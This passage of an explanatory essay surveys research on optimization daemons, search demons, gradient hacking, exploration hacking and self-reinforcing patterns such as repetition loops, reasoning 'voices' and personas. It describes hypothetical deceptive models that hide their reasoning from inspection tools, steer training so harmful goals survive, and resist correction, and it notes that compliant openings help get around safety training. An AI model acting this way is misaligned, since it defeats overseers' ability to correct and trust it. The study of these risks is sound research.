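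In *Open question* (2018), Christiano posed a narrower version of the problem, asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a task is always free of daemons. Suppose a daemon reasons at length about whether it should predict well, and concludes that it should. We could replace that reasoning with the answer "yes", which would make the circuit smaller and leave it unable to decide to predict badly. If the daemon instead helps solve the task, the part that does so must be a smaller circuit inside it, which we could keep while discarding the rest.

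Evan Hubinger argued in 2019, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, that this may not be enough. The smallest circuit that can handle a great many tasks of the form "classify this image according to these training examples" may be one that runs a learning procedure on the examples and then uses whatever model it finds. But the smallest procedure for finding a model doesn't necessarily find the smallest model. It might find a deceptive one for some task, and the minimal circuit would then run that model.

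Here the possible optimizer is a part of the system, unlike in most discussions of mesa-optimization. The whole circuit searches for a good policy, but the model it finds and runs could be optimizing for something else. Minimizing the outer circuit removes waste only from that circuit, not from the model it finds.

The main objection in the comments was that a minimal circuit would store good policies directly instead of learning them. Hubinger replied that storing them would take too large a circuit when there are enough tasks. For example, it is hard to see how a table of answers could beat something like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The critic agreed that a table wouldn't win but still expected clever direct methods to do better than learning. Another commenter noticed that the formal proof uses no property of deception, so it would work for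 any other trait. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then there is also a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. It is still unknown whether such a set exists.

Efficiency therefore doesn't rule out daemons, but these arguments don't show that daemons are likely. Gradient descent also doesn't find minimal circuits, so a proof either way would have limited relevance to real networks.

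### Predictors that make their predictions come true

A part of the system can profit at other people's expense without having a hidden goal. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a machine learns to predict whatever its users ask about. Its makers only want it to be accurate, but the characters come to suspect that it could end up shaping events. An economist in the story compares the machine's insides to a prediction market, in which small predictors gain influence by being right when others are wrong. A predictor in such a market can profit by betting on something unexpected and then helping to bring it about.

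Suppose depositors consult the machine about their bank. If it forecasts a 5% chance of failure, they stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it forecasts 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 90% of the time, so either forecast would be accurate.

Suppose the forecast stands at 5%, and the machine scores each sub-predictor by the logarithm of the factor by which it raised the probability of the actual outcome. A sub-predictor that leaves the forecast alone scores zero. One that moves it to 90% scores about 2.9 if the bank fails and about −2.3 if it survives, for an average of about 2.4. It can achieve this without having bank failure as a goal, or even representing that its forecast causes one. If the machine tries enough sub-predictors and keeps those with the highest scores, it will tend to keep the ones that start panics.

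Whether part of the system becomes an optimizer with its own goal depends on how the system assigns credit. If it learns only from old records, its predictions can't affect the answers, so no feedback loop forms. Even when people act on its predictions, an ordinary gradient update only moves the forecast toward what happened. A 5% forecast that leads to failures 5% of the time therefore stays the same on average. Training can reward a 90% forecast only after random exploration, competition among sub-predictors, a part that plans ahead, or something similar has tried it. The risk is therefore greater for a system that learns continually from its effects on the world than for one that imitates a fixed collection of text.

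### Evidence of learned search

There is now good evidence that training can produce networks that optimize or plan internally, but much less evidence that any of them has a goal distinct from its task.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences of numbers. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, which the network had to infer as it went along. The trained weights of a simplified one-layer network showed that it had learned to carry out one step of gradient descent almost exactly. It applied this step to a temporary model of the sequence that existed only in its activations. A standard transformer with seven attention layers improved with longer sequences in almost the same way as seven steps of a more elaborate method.

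The inner objective was to reduce the squared error on the sequence so far, which closely matched the training loss but didn't suit every new task. The researchers gave the networks a list of unrelated input-output pairs and asked for the output that went with a final input. The networks had learned to link every item to the next one, so they also linked each output to the following, unrelated input. Their predictions were worse than they should have been, and for a while worsened as the list grew. This is a small example of an inner objective that suited the training data but not a later problem, but it isn't evidence that a part was working against the rest.

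In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that chooses moves for the chess engine Leela, with the engine's usual search program switched off. On about 22,500 difficult puzzles, they replaced the network's activity at one square of the board with its activity from a slightly altered position. When that square was the destination of the network's second move, after the opponent's reply, the effect in one middle layer was typically like reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no known special role, the largest effect was more like a drop from 50% to 37%. A simple classifier could also predict the second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

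This shows that the network looks ahead along the best line of play, but searching also means comparing alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. Neither result points to a goal other than winning. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solved correctly, so their experiments couldn't easily have revealed such a goal.

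Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the level impossible. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read from the network whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together these readings formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered these plans, the network's behavior changed to match. The plans served the task the network was trained on, and the researchers found no competing aim.

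*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer that explores a branching set of paths. With k layers, it can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 5 steps with five layers and 33 with eight. Gradient-based training can find this solution if the examples include suitable step-by-step reasoning. This theoretical result weakens the hope that search is too complicated for gradient descent to find, but the goal of the search still comes from the task.

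The closest thing to a conflict between parts comes from another study of Leela's network. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally, but late layers overrode it, usually in favor of a quiet move over a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from this bias toward safe moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

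Here one part of a network finds the right answer and another part prevents the network from using it, even though the same training objective shaped both. But the late layers don't appear to pursue a goal of their own. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, adding the last layer raised the playing rating from 1,670 to 2,268. That layer is very useful in most positions but harmful in a minority, like the overly general rules in Holland's classifier systems. A preference for safe moves can cause this conflict even if the late layers aren't searching for anything.

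None of these studies reports a part that kept searching for ways to reach its own goal when the task called for something else.

### How much the evolution analogy supports

There is no direct evidence for daemons, so much of the case for them rests on the human example. Yudkowsky wrote in *Thou Art Godshatter* that evolution's single criterion "was not faithfully transmitted" to the brains it built. People use contraception, and a taste for sweet food that once helped them find scarce nutrition now contributes to obesity. The example establishes that an optimization process can produce an optimizer with different goals. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more for it, calling it an evocative analogy and saying they didn't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

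They also noted that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, whereas gradient descent adjusts a model's individual parameters directly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify each connection. This bottleneck, which gradient descent doesn't have, favors compact, general mechanisms such as a capacity to plan.

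In essays published in 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope took this kind of objection further, arguing that gradient descent is more like a person's lifetime of learning than like evolution. Evolution sets up the learning process and its built-in rewards, and each person then acquires values by learning. A person who grows up today is also a new learner with different experiences, rather than an ancestral human moved to a new environment. On this view, the gap between human values and reproduction is weak evidence about how a trained network will behave in new situations.

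This criticism of the analogy seems largely right, but it doesn't remove the underlying problem. The maze example doesn't depend on a genome, since looking for doors and looking for red things earn the same reward under any training method. Defenders can also reply that AI development has its own outer loop, in which developers choose architectures and training methods based on how well the resulting models perform. Hubinger and colleagues noted that automating the choice of architecture could bring back something like the genetic bottleneck.

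Dai's original evidence is also open to dispute. A commenter on the reposted message pointed to experiments in which rats and mice had fewer surviving young when crowded, without any influence from new ideas. A similar effect in people would weaken Dai's explanation of low fertility, though it would still be true that people knowingly use contraception to avoid having children.

Evolution also continues to act on people who have goals other than reproduction. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems like this, in which a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, corrects a faster inner one that may be misguided. Once a network's training has ended, nothing corrects it automatically in this way, so developers have to notice the problem and train it again.

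In the analogy with evolution, a person is a whole organism that evolution produced, just as a mesa-optimizer is a whole network that training produced. The human example therefore doesn't show that one part of an organism can pursue a goal against the rest. A closer comparison would be a gene or cell that spreads at the expense of the body it belongs to.

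## Could a pattern shape its own training so that it survives?

Some genes spread at their body's expense by exploiting how reproduction works. Training has exploitable weaknesses too. Gradient descent follows only the slope at the network's current position, so a much better solution behind a small rise in loss doesn't affect its direction. A pattern that happened to benefit from this could survive without helping the network or having any goal.

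### Walls beside a rolling ball

The alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrated this with a fable in *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020). A ball rolls down a hilly landscape, where position represents the parameter settings and height represents the loss. A steep drop lies just to one side, behind a small bump. Random noise jostles the ball and should eventually push it over the bump, but the bump beside the ball gets taller as the ball rolls along. In a standard physical model of jostling, the average wait for a jump grows exponentially with the bump's height. If the height rises from 2 to 10 times the strength of the noise, the wait becomes about 3,000 times as long.

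The first bumps lie beside the path by chance. Sometimes two of them push the ball in different directions, and it can follow only one. The winning bump keeps steering the ball, and the other no longer affects it. After many such contests, the ball tends to roll between high walls that keep it away from competing walls, and it descends very slowly.

Wentworth called these walls demons. A search demon in this sense is a pattern that persists by exploiting flaws in the search process that produced it. Unlike Yudkowsky's optimization daemon, it doesn't have to search for anything itself.

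The fable doesn't explain how a wall could reshape the hill, and Wentworth admitted he had no good mathematical description of the process, but the post's real examples are clearer. Chemical systems tend to move toward states with less free energy, but they often have to cross an energy barrier first. Some early chemicals happened to raise or lower these barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves, which eventually led to life. In a company, people try things and keep what makes money, but managers decide what to try. They may favor projects that make them look good, including projects that change how the company evaluates managers. Wentworth also gave the example of genes that bias their own inheritance.

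### A trap, a feedback loop or an optimizer

A search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is lower than everything near it but not the lowest overall. A commenter asked Wentworth how a demon differs from a local minimum. The commenter had brought up H59, the Eurisko rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries, and bet that Eurisko would have stayed stuck with it forever if Lenat had let the program run.

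Wentworth replied that what matters is the process that produces demons, not their intelligence. In the chemical example, that process is evolution, which often favors organisms that store free energy, while the original process uses it up. When a ball rolls into the first pit it meets, there has been no selection among pits. The ball in the fable passes many bumps, and those that steer it best are systematically more likely to stay beside it. On this account, H59 is probably not a demon, because no series of rival credit-takers was competing to replace it.

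Another commenter thought this was still not enough, because a feedback loop isn't an optimizer unless it makes deliberate choices to reinforce itself. That standard is too strict for the process as a whole, since natural selection produces eyes without deliberate choices. But it is a fair warning about individual patterns, because a wall that won a hundred contests may just have a shape that traps balls very well, without doing any searching.

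Wentworth also suggested that demons can arise only if bumps that steer the ball well now tend to steer it well later. If the landscape is just noise, success in one stretch has no bearing on success in the next. This condition is much like Lewontin's requirement that offspring resemble their parents. Wentworth didn't know how to measure this property, or how much of it a search needs before demons appear.

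### A landscape with demons built in

Within weeks, a programmer writing as DaemonicSigil had built a small example, described in *Tessellating Hills* (2020). It uses gradient descent to minimize

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σ x_j · splotch_j(x)

where j runs from 1 to 16, so the search has 17 coordinates in total. The first term is the official objective. Every unit of progress along x₀ lowers the loss by 1, and this can go on forever.

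The second term adds hills. Each "splotch" is a sum of five random waves that repeat every 2π units in every direction. Its value depends on all 17 coordinates, and the term multiplies it by its own coordinate, x_j. The search starts with every coordinate at zero, where the hills have no height. As the search moves along x₇, for example, the hills from the seventh splotch grow.

The constant ε is 0.0025, which keeps this growth slow. Suppose the steepest slope of one pattern along x₀ is 2. The pattern can then cancel the official objective's slope of 1 only once x_j reaches 200, since 0.0025 × 200 × 2 = 1. (Several patterns acting together can do it sooner.)

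Random noise alone would take far too long to get there. The program takes steps of length 0.2 in the downhill direction and adds noise of about the same total size, spread over all 17 coordinates. After 2,500 steps, the noise alone would typically have moved each coordinate by only about 2.4.

But a slanted ridge can turn some of the motion along x₀ into motion along x₇. If the seventh pattern contains such a ridge, motion along x₇ strengthens the pattern, which then turns even more of the motion along x₀ into motion along x₇. Patterns without a suitable ridge don't benefit from this feedback loop.

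The program ran for 5,000 steps. For roughly the first 2,500, x₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to strengthen itself rapidly. x₀ rose more slowly after about step 3,500, and from step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley. Without hills, x₀ would have kept rising by about 0.2 per step.

The run clearly shows a self-reinforcing pattern stopping a search, but it is less clear that patterns competed. One commenter got a similar result with a single sideways coordinate and hills that grew 40 times as fast. That version has only one splotch, so splotches could not have competed. Some random landscapes didn't trap the search, and DaemonicSigil took this as a sign that selection still mattered. Another commenter examined one of these landscapes and found that its ridges ran exactly at right angles to x₀. Even there, progress slowed sharply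 after about 15,000 steps. This commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the search gets caught on the first slanted ridge it meets.

The fixed step length may also have contributed. If the sideways slope is ten times the slope along x₀, a step of 0.2 advances x₀ by only about 0.02. A commenter suspected that ordinary gradient descent, whose steps grow with the slope, would behave differently. The experiment also used no weight decay, which would have pulled each x_j back toward zero and so flattened the hills.

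The biggest limitation is that the feedback is built into the formula. DaemonicSigil multiplied each pattern by the coordinate it could push, and agreed with a commenter that the model was contrived. In a real network, moving the parameters in some direction doesn't necessarily strengthen whatever pushed them that way. It does in some cases, such as when experts in a mixture-of-experts model get more training because they already get more text. But a designed landscape can't show whether such loops are common in real networks.

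### Going around, going back

Unlike a ball on a hillside, a large network can move in billions of directions, so a barrier that blocks a few of them leaves the rest open. A point where the slope is zero is a local minimum only if the loss curves upward in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, one zero-slope point in 1,024 would be a minimum in a network with 10 parameters, and one in about 10³⁰ in a network with 100. Real landscapes aren't this random, but the calculation shows why researchers expect minima that trap training to be rare in large networks.

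This favors the skeptics but isn't decisive. A commenter reran the *Tessellating Hills* program with 1,000 sideways dimensions and 10,000 steps, and the search still appeared to be heading for a minimum. Extra dimensions help less if each one comes with its own self-strengthening hills, as it does in that program.

Developers also have a defense that the ball lacks. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that an algorithm working offline can return to a checkpoint, start again from a random position or run several searches at once. A search demon can slow such an algorithm but can't trap it forever. If 30% of runs get trapped, the chance that five independent runs all get trapped is about 0.2%. Restarts help much less if traps are the normal outcome. If 99% of runs get trapped, all five will get trapped about 95% of the time.

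Restarts also require someone to notice the problem. A network with a low loss and an unwanted behavior looks like a success, so the problem is harder to spot than a search that stops making progress. A developer who does notice still needs a checkpoint from before the behavior took hold, and has to change something to keep the behavior from returning.

The same commenter saw a greater danger in systems that act in the world while they learn. An attacker can steal such a system's resources and use them to attack it again. Restoring an old checkpoint would bring back the parameters, but not money the system had already spent.

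Other changes to the search can help too. Simulated annealing, for example, starts with a lot of noise and gradually reduces it, which lets the search escape early traps. Wentworth still expected demons in any imperfect search, but thought their form would depend on what information the search uses.

### A model that knows it is being trained

Unlike the examples so far, Evan Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* (2019) considers a model with knowledge that a search is going on. Gradient hacking means that a trained model, or a part of one, influences how training changes it so that its goals or structure survive.

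In Hubinger's scenario, a model pretends to share its developers' goals. Because the tools that can detect deceptive reasoning are expensive, the developers plan to use them only once, after training. A model that knew this would expect to get caught, so it might try to steer training toward a version of itself that behaves in the same harmful way without the reasoning the tools can detect.

Hubinger argued that this might not be very difficult, because gradient descent is local. The model would only need to create a ridge of poor performance between itself and the best solutions, without changing where those solutions are. Suppose the model would perform terribly if its goal changed. Gradient descent works out the effect of changing each parameter while holding the others fixed, so every small change to the goal would look harmful. Because the failure would never occur, there would be no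 training pressure to remove whatever causes it.

In *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021), Richard Ngo explained that this fails as described because a threat the model never carries out has no effect on the gradient. Suppose training rewards a trait with one point per unit, and the model fails completely if the trait exceeds 10. At 9.9, the gradient still favors more of the trait, because the failure above 10 doesn't affect the gradient below it. An update of 0.3 then takes the trait to 10.2, and the model fails. Training pushes the trait back, and this repeats until something else changes.

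A gradual penalty would affect the slope, but only by making the model perform worse. For example, let the score be

x − ½kx²

where x is the amount of the trait and k is the strength of the self-imposed penalty. If k is 0.1, training stops increasing the trait at 10, where the trait adds 10 points and the penalty takes away 5. But k also depends on parameters that training can change. Reducing it to 0.09 raises the score from 5 to 5.5, so training weakens the penalty, and the trait starts growing again.

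Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that gradient hacking is extremely difficult. Gradients reach every parameter that affects the output, so if a protective mechanism steers training by changing the output, training can change the mechanism too. A mechanism that never affects the output receives no gradient, but it also can't protect anything. This extends the shared-gradient argument from ordinary circuits to the mechanisms that defend them.

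Hubinger replied to Ngo that a deceptive model might already perform perfectly in training, in which case changing its goal would earn no extra reward and the goal would change only by random drift. This corresponds to removing the first x from the formula. The score is then highest when the trait is zero, where the penalty subtracts nothing from the score and training does not weaken it. Noise would occasionally move the trait away from zero, so a little pressure to weaken the penalty would remain. Ngo doubted that this case matters much, because real environments are too complicated for perfect performance and developers can keep setting harder tasks.

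Hubinger's original mechanism has few defenders now. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) reports that Hubinger no longer endorses the example. In 2021, members of the research group EleutherAI tried to build an example of gradient hacking by hand. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports that they found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. Their failure is modest evidence that gradient hacking is difficult, since people who can set a network's weights directly have more freedom than a model in training.

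EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the version most relevant to internal conflict, in which an agent sits inside a larger network. The agent would have to shape the network's loss so that reducing it also served the agent's objective. This seems even harder than gradient hacking by a whole model, because the agent controls only some of the computation and the gradient can change everything around it.

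Hubinger's remedy for the original scenario doesn't depend on how that scenario would work. Developers could inspect the model throughout training and catch deception before the model can remove the evidence. Hubinger noted that the inspection tools would have to be efficient enough to run many times, which would be easier if training took fewer, larger steps. Comparing successive checkpoints could also show what each stage of training had changed.

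### Resistance without reasoning

*Genes did misalignment first* (2025), by Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, separates two ideas that are often called gradient hacking. In the first, a model with its own goals works out that training might change them and acts to prevent it. In the second, a circuit survives training because it happens to resist change, much as some genes spread by biasing meiosis (the cell division that produces eggs and sperm) in their favor.

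Elmore expected the second kind to be more common where training can't fully reach part of a model, or where disturbing that part would increase the loss. For instance, developers sometimes freeze some layers while training others, and any habit that depends only on the frozen layers will survive, even if nothing in those layers detects that training is taking place. A harmful circuit that shares its weights with a useful one may survive too.

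A commenter connected this second kind with optimization daemons and said that one network could contain several of them. The commenter didn't know of any cases in neural networks but cited H59 as an example from an older program. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might disrupt daemons by making it hard for their pieces to work together. It might also favor circuits with redundant copies.

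Changing what the model believes, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, should distinguish the two kinds. A model that protects its goal by reasoning about training should stop if it becomes convinced that no training is happening. A circuit that merely resists change would be just as hard to remove whatever the model believed.

Deliberate attempts to influence a selection process are rare even outside AI. Peahens affect which genes spread when they choose mates with showy tails, but they aren't trying to direct evolution. Eugenics is perhaps the clearest human case, because its supporters understood something about heredity and set out to change which traits people would inherit. Even this example is doubtful if its supporters were really driven by an evolved tendency to favor their own relatives and used heredity as an excuse.

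### When the model produces its own training data

The argument that gradients expose any protective mechanism is strongest when the training data are fixed. A model learning to predict a collection of text can't choose which passage comes next. In reinforcement learning, however, the model's own attempts are the data, and a behavior it never tries can't earn a reward. This supports the worry about gradient hacking, because the model can have some influence over training without creating a ridge in the loss.

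To keep training from reinforcing a behavior, a model would have to avoid it very consistently, because even rare behaviors can occur by chance in a long run. In a run of 100 million attempts, about as many as Beam's, a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt will occur about 100 times, and training can then reinforce it. If the chance is one in a billion, the behavior will probably never occur, but developers could still show the model examples of it.

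Ngo's *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022) defines gradient hacking by two conditions that cover both forms of training. The model has knowledge about how training might go that the training algorithm isn't using, and it uses this knowledge to influence its training over the medium term. Ngo worried that the effect might last until developers release the model, or until the model can do harm in some other way.

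Ngo later changed these terms, using "credit hacking" as the general name, "exploration hacking" for controlling which behaviors occur during reinforcement learning, and "gradient hacking" for exploiting gradient descent itself. Evidence for exploration hacking is not evidence that a model can build a barrier against gradients. Ngo thought such barriers unlikely, since local minima are rare in networks with so many parameters. But a model might still influence the direction of its training at a point where a small change has large consequences. Training would eventually weaken the decision to do this, but other parts of the model might have changed more by then.

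Ngo also doubted that this is a natural category. Suppose a model knows that taking over a data center would earn a high reward but never does it, because it has learned to obey people. The model has knowledge that is unavailable to the training process, and its choice prevents training from reinforcing the takeover, so it meets the definition. Yet it is only acting on its goals, and most people would be glad that it did. People who think carefully about their values, knowing that this will change what they care about, might also count.

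### What recent tests can measure

Some language models have acted strategically to avoid being changed by training, at least in artificial experiments. It is harder to tell whether a model could make such resistance last.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) addresses this question indirectly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example questions with correct answers. Developers can use it to check whether a model that scores badly on a test of dangerous abilities is hiding what it can do. If the model could resist the fine-tuning, a low score afterward would be misleading.

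The post draws on research into tamper resistance, the ability of a model's safety features to survive later fine-tuning by someone who wants to remove them. In one method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), researchers repeatedly simulate fine-tuning attacks and adjust the model's parameters so that the safety features withstand them. The researchers control the parameters, the data and the optimizer, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning still consistently undo the protection. A model trying to protect itself can influence only its own internal activity and outputs, so the problem should be at least as hard for it.

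This is reasonably good evidence about current models and supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't rule out resistant parameters. Methods like TAR may be poor at finding them. These methods also usually start after the main training is over, whereas an inner optimizer might appear earlier. Removing dangerous material from the original training data gives protection that lasts much longer under fine-tuning, but the resulting model lacks the knowledge rather than hiding it.

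The result also doesn't extend to reinforcement learning. One commenter on the post said it was well established that gradient hacking is possible there. The commenter thought a model might use it to acquire a behavior that appears only in response to a rare trigger, which fine-tuning would struggle to remove unless developers knew the trigger. Someone who had once tried to elicit such hacking replied that the attempt hadn't worked very well, and questioned how well established the possibility was.

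*Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?*, a post from February 2026, discusses a pattern that might have strengthened itself without any plan to do so. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, often explains its good intentions unasked. The post develops a hypothesis from a researcher known as Janus. When the model writes that it cares about people, those words become part of the text it responds to, so it is more likely to continue in a caring way. If the complete answer earns a reward, training strengthens both the statement and the motives that went with it. Later answers then contain more such statements.

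The post suggests that a model might activate the circuits behind its motives by writing about them, which would open those circuits to reinforcement when training assigns credit. In many networks, a neuron whose input is below zero produces no output and blocks the gradient, so a circuit that depends on silent neurons changes little. Training can also weaken active circuits, so writing about motives would help preserve them only if the model's answers tended to score well.

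The evidence for the hypothesis is mostly the model's unusual way of writing. Experiments in which narrow training had broad effects provide some indirect support. In one, models trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds started to sound old-fashioned on other subjects. But Anthropic's grading may simply have rewarded declarations of virtue, with no loop involved. A better test would be to train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, remove the statements about motives from one copy's answers before each update, and compare how the copies behave in new situations.

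Janus believes the model mostly did this intuitively, not as a strategy, so it wouldn't be gradient hacking in Hubinger's sense. It would still be a self-reinforcing pattern, and a welcome one if the motives it strengthened were good. According to the post, the loop would amplify whatever motives a model started with, including bad ones.

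## Can rival patterns arise while the system is running?

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so gradient updates no longer weaken parts that make its answers worse. But its computation still changes as it runs, because each token it produces is added to its context, the input text it uses to choose the next token. A pattern that shapes one sentence can therefore produce words that trigger the same pattern in the next.

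Any unity the system has during a run must therefore come from the trained weights and the shared context. The weights supply the same habits at every step, including useful ones such as checking an answer. The context makes everything written so far, including errors as well as sound reasoning, available to every later step, so the model can correct an earlier mistake or build on it.

### Sentences that repeat themselves

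The simplest self-reinforcing pattern in a running model is a repeated sentence. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and had it always choose the most probable next word. When it continued a passage about a lunar crater, it wrote that the crater was on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then kept repeating that sentence. Only about 0.02% of sentences in the articles repeat the one before.

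To measure the effect, the researchers took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources and fed the model each one repeated many times. More than 90% of the words were more probable the second time a sentence appeared than the first. Their probability kept rising with further copies, then leveled off. Even strings of random words showed the effect, but ordinary sentences started out more probable and reached high values after fewer copies. The researchers suspect that when the last few words match an earlier passage, the model has learned the shortcut of copying the word that came next there.

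How long a loop lasts depends on this ceiling and on how the model chooses words. Suppose a sentence has 15 words and each reaches a probability of 0.9. A model that always picks the most probable word will repeat the sentence forever. One that picks words at random according to their probabilities will complete another exact copy only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). If the ceiling is 0.99, it will complete another copy 86% of the time and produce about six more on average.

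Newer models still get stuck in repetition loops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models competition mathematics problems and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token passage at least 20 times. With little randomness in word choice, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its answers and a related 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. Looping largely disappeared with more randomness. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) still lists repetition as a problem in long chats and in small models run on personal computers, and *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes loops in models with up to 31 billion parameters.

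Speech models have the same weakness. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

A loop can start for one reason and continue for another. Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a path-finding task in which the example solutions took the right step 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. If a model can't distinguish the right step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 70% evenly over all five. Each then gets 14%, so going back becomes the most probable single choice, even though it makes no progress. Once the model starts repeating itself, it assigns increasing probability to the repetition, which makes the loop harder to leave.

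Such a loop competes with every other continuation for probability, but nothing in it searches or pursues a goal. Its copies also vary too little for selection to improve them, and the loop ends when the run does.

Developers can suppress loops with a penalty that makes words less probable once they have appeared, but it also penalizes repetition the text needs. In one test in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a strong penalty turned the refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". Xu and colleagues instead trained their model on artificially repeated sentences, so that it learned to make each copy less probable than the last. After this training, about 2.9% of its sentences still repeated the previous one, far above the human rate.

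### Several voices in one chain of thought

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, can also sustain several competing lines of thought. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each chain of thought, estimated how many perspectives it contained, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective, and assigned every word to one of them. In the reasoning about one chemistry problem, Gemini found five perspectives, including a skeptical checker of assumptions and one that recalled similar reactions.

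The reasoning models wrote this way much more than ordinary chat models did. After adjusting for length, the share of chains in which the model asked and answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model.

To check the method, the researchers ran it on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. The estimated number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number. Gemini assigned 82% of words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This is good evidence that the method can separate real speakers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show that the method can tell several characters from one person thinking aloud, who might also write "Wait, that can't be right."

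Kim and colleagues ran the causal test on a smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They found an internal feature that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the feature in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%. Strengthening the feature also led the model to check its results about six more times per puzzle, which explains part of the gain.

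Reinforcement learning can produce the same habit without rewarding it. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on similar puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. The model began to question itself and raise conflicting ideas. By step 120, Gemini identified two personas, one methodical and one more exploratory, that referred to themselves as "we". In another experiment, the researchers first trained models on example solutions written as either dialogues or monologues. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, a model that started with dialogues reached 40% accuracy, compared with about 18% for one that started with monologues.

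Are these voices subagents? Kim and colleagues argue that the conversational structure is more than style, and the steering experiment supports this, since changing the structure changed how well the model reasoned. They don't take a position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating such a discussion.

But a style can be useful without containing any agents, and for now the voices seem better described as a style. Strengthening one feature increased questions, changes of perspective, disagreements and reconciliations together, as a general habit of arguing would. The voices also share the same weights, and nothing rewards one for prevailing over another. A subagent would have to keep pushing toward the same outcome after the others had refuted it, and the experiments didn't test for this. One test would be to delete a voice's contributions halfway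 through, let the model continue from there many times, and see whether the same voice returned with the same aim.

### Personas and what might lie behind them

A character that lasts for a whole conversation is a stronger candidate for having goals than a voice that appears for a few sentences. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defines a persona as a character that a language model has learned to simulate. A model needs such characters to predict text. For example, to continue a story in which David secretly wants the job that Linda is applying for, it needs some representation of what David wants. On their account, later training refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it.

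Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability to a helpful Assistant and 1% to a malicious one, and that a malicious Assistant would put insecure code in half its answers and a helpful one in only 1%. After one example of insecure code, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a malicious Assistant to 34%, and after two, to 96%. Frank used the Price equation to show that this kind of updating has the same form as natural selection.

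That would explain why models that learned to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people, and why inoculation prompting prevents this, since insecure code is not evidence of malice when the user asked for it. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of this account, in which training only updates such probabilities, goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

The context can shift the balance between characters during a run without changing the weights. If an answer to a harmful request opens with "Sure, I'm happy to help", the model is more likely to comply in the rest of the answer, and many methods of getting around safety training exploit this. Marks and colleagues also cite research in which emotional conversations moved models away from their usual Assistant behavior.

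Two incompatible habits can be enough to cause a conflict within a single reply. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, began its answer with "No", and then apologized and said it was true. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model treats the Assistant both as someone who says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and as someone who knows the answer.

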